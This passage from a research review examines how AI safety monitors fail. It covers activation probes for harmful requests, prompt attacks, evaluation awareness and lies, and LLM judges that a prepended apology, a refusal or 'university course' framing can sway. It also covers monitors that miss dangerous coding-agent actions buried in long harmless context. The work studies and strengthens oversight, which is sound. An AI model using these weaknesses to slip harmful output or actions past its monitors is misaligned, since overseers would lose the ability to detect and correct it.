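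These counts depend on the cutoffs. The share of Llama features that count as shortcuts is 14% with a retention threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and 56% with a threshold of 0.7. If the simple check requires a feature to be twice as common on malicious prompts, only one of the 14 shortcuts passes.

Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. A feature that detects attempts to steal a password would lose its weight if Mosscap were left out, even though it is relevant to the task. A superficial cue that several datasets share could keep its weight whichever dataset is left out.

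Fomin also did not find that the shortcuts caused the gap. Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe changed its average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. On Gemma, removing the 22 shortcuts raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points.

He also trained a classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from the activations, and it was right 89% of the time. That shows only that the activations contain information about the dataset. When he removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy at detecting attacks in left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify the dataset evidently also help to identify attacks, so deleting them removes useful information too.

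### Harmful requests and their usual phrasing

Leaving out a dataset changes topic, format and style all at once. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested phrasing more directly. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". This changes the correct label, so it tests for overstability. They then had GPT-4o reword the harmless look-alikes.

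The table shows accuracy on prompts based on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, for probes on three models:

| | Original harmful prompts | Harmless look-alikes | Reworded look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the harmless look-alikes but few of the reworded ones, which suggests they relied heavily on the phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words.

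The look-alikes aren't perfect controls. GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some look-alikes may have been nonsense that the rewording repaired. The comparison also lacks reworded *harmful* prompts, which would show whether a request about a bomb can pass as harmless in the same way. Some indirect evidence suggests it can, since probes trained on BeaverTails, a different set of harmful questions, caught only 12% to 43% of the AdvBench prompts.

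Wang and colleagues argue that the language models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that knowledge. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. But these were the original prompts, which a model could also classify by their usual phrasing. Asking about the look-alikes would better test whether the models understand harmfulness.

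### Two formats for the same purpose

Researchers also use probes to study whether a model can tell a test from real use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and ordinary user messages as examples of real use. She then had a language model rewrite the user messages as multiple-choice questions and in other benchmark formats. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. The format was the likely cause, because making the messages more formal without changing their structure had almost no effect, and she had matched the original training prompts for length.

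Devbunova also trained a probe on both purposes in both formats. It misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted user messages, and she concludes that it had learned the underlying difference. That doesn't follow, because the held-out prompts she tested it on came from the same four datasets. The probe could have learned to recognize the language model's rewriting style, or the dialogues she used as informal tests. Leaving a whole dataset out of training would help check this.

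### Probes for lies

Probes for lying have the same problem, because the lies in their training data usually come with instructions to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published designs on 8,916 answers from three language models. Half were true answers that the models gave as an ordinary assistant, and the rest were false answers they gave while playing 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

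In the basic test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could score perfectly by recognizing the character's prompt. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

They then built tests that set truth against other cues. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer breaks the formatting rule, "(13)", while the wrong one follows it, "[11]". The table gives AUC on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the published probes and a new one:

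| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
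| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes were trained on data in which instructions to lie distinguished dishonest examples from honest ones, and they did worse than guessing once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The next two were trained on examples in which the instructions didn't predict the label, and their performance hardly changed.

All four probes failed the formatting test, which shows that obeying the instruction affected their scores more than truth did. They could still have been sensitive to truth. The fourth probe's results also suggest that "obedience" isn't a single cue, because the probe ranked true answers above false ones when the truth went against the character but not when the truth broke a formatting rule.

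Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe with added examples in which the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer, so, as they say, its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its result with the character prompts is more informative, because its training included no such characters. But other confounding cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests that set truth against another cue, yet its AUC with the character prompts was 0.171.

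### Whether playing a character counts as lying

How we judge these probes also depends on what they are supposed to detect. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, since a false claim can mislead users whatever the reason for it. By that standard, a probe should flag the medieval physician's false claims.

*Position* (2026) uses the opposite standard. It tests published deception probes on sarcasm, translations of somebody else's lie, and role-play as characters such as a medieval peasant. It labels all of these honest because nobody is trying to deceive, and counts the probes' frequent flags as false alarms. A probe that flags every false statement would therefore pass one study and fail the other. Before choosing distractors to test a monitor, a developer has to decide whether it should detect falsehood or intent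 to deceive.

Some evidence suggests that deception probes detect more than the wording of their training prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes from prompts about different kinds of deception, such as forgery and white lies. Six of the probes formed a group whose scores correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, while control probes formed a separate group. The six seem to share a direction in the activations. That direction could represent deception, or it could represent falsehood in general, which is also present in sarcasm and recited lies.

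### Judges that trust an apology

Developers often have a language model judge which of two responses is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 such judges, now outdated, on 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and similar topics. They altered the responses in several ways that shouldn't affect safety. For example, they added an opening apology that said the chatbot could not answer, but left the rest of the response unchanged. They also had a language model reword responses at greater length.

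They measured the effect in two ways:

- The judge compared a response with its own edited copy, where the right verdict is a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the edited copy won minus the percentage that it lost.
- The judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers edited all the responses from one of them. The score is the change in that model's win rate, in percentage points.

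| Judge | Apology, edited copy | Apology, two models | Wordier, edited copy | Wordier, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

The paper's headline figure, that apologies can shift preferences by up to 98%, comes from the edited copies, where the apology is the only difference. Even a slight preference for it can therefore decide nearly every comparison. The 15-point shift better indicates how much an apology could distort a real comparison of two models. That is still large compared with the 0.5-point change in win rates from rerunning GPT-4 Turbo on the same pairs. Extra length made almost no difference in the realistic test.

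A closing offer of further help serves as a rough control for adding a sentence. It shifted GPT-4 Turbo's score on edited copies by −14, compared with +97 for the apology, so the apology's effect wasn't due to added text in general. But the offer came at the end of the response and the apology at the beginning, so position might matter too.

### Whether panels help

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into panels that decided by majority vote. The best panel consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. It was more robust than the typical single judge, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected its verdicts.

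A majority vote can cancel biases only if they point in different directions. In the realistic test, Llama 3 70B favored whichever response came first by 18 points, while Claude 3 Sonnet favored the second by 16. All three judges leaned toward apologies, by 1 to 6 points, so a vote could not cancel that bias. The researchers chose this panel based on its members' results on these same tests, so its advantage may be smaller on new data.

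### A follow-up with noise floors

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested eight judges that label one reply at a time as safe or unsafe. They placed fixed texts before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals without altering the replies themselves. One text begins with a refusal and then introduces the harmful reply as hypothetical. Another says that the material is for a university course. The table shows how often each text changed a correct "unsafe" verdict to "safe":

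| Judge | Noise floor | Refusal | University course | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to ignore tone and framing | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% | 2.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The disclaimer also comes first and is longer than the refusal, but it changed far fewer of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, so length doesn't explain the refusal's effect. The refusal also gave the model no good reason to judge a reply safe, because the general instructions already said that a reply that begins by refusing but then gives harmful details is unsafe.

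Sampling noise explains little of the 19.9%, which fell only to 18.2% when Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts. Human annotators reviewed 100 changed verdicts from the whole study and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. In the other 10, the benchmark had labeled a harmful reply as a refusal.

Some of the added texts made judges more accurate. The disclaimer, which warns that the following material is illegal, led Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag 10 harmful replies it had missed without it, and never made it miss one it had flagged. Such a warning is some evidence that the material is harmful.

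The vulnerability therefore depends on the judge, the text and the instructions. The "hypothetical" framing in the refusal text may have contributed as much to the effect as the refusal itself. The general-purpose judges were small or mid-sized models, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

### Monitors in actual use

There is little direct public evidence on whether the monitors AI companies run rely on surface wording. The probe studies above tested probes built for research, not probes deployed by companies. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are real moderation models, but Zhou and colleagues tested them on benchmark replies from older chatbots, not live traffic.

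*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes research that informed the probes Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main problem it reports is that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

A basic probe scores each token and averages the scores, so it can miss a harmful request surrounded by harmless text. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a mean above zero. In a 100-token prompt, the mean is (100 − 80) / 100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it. With 9,900 harmless tokens added, the mean is (100 − 9,980) / 10,000, or about −1, and the probe misses the request. Kramár and colleagues did better with probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average, though they found that reliable detection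 also required varied training data.

Language models that read transcripts can have trouble with length too. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions by coding agents 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. This is a distractor effect, but it is weak evidence about the effect of wording. Length also affects some monitors more than others. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict this.
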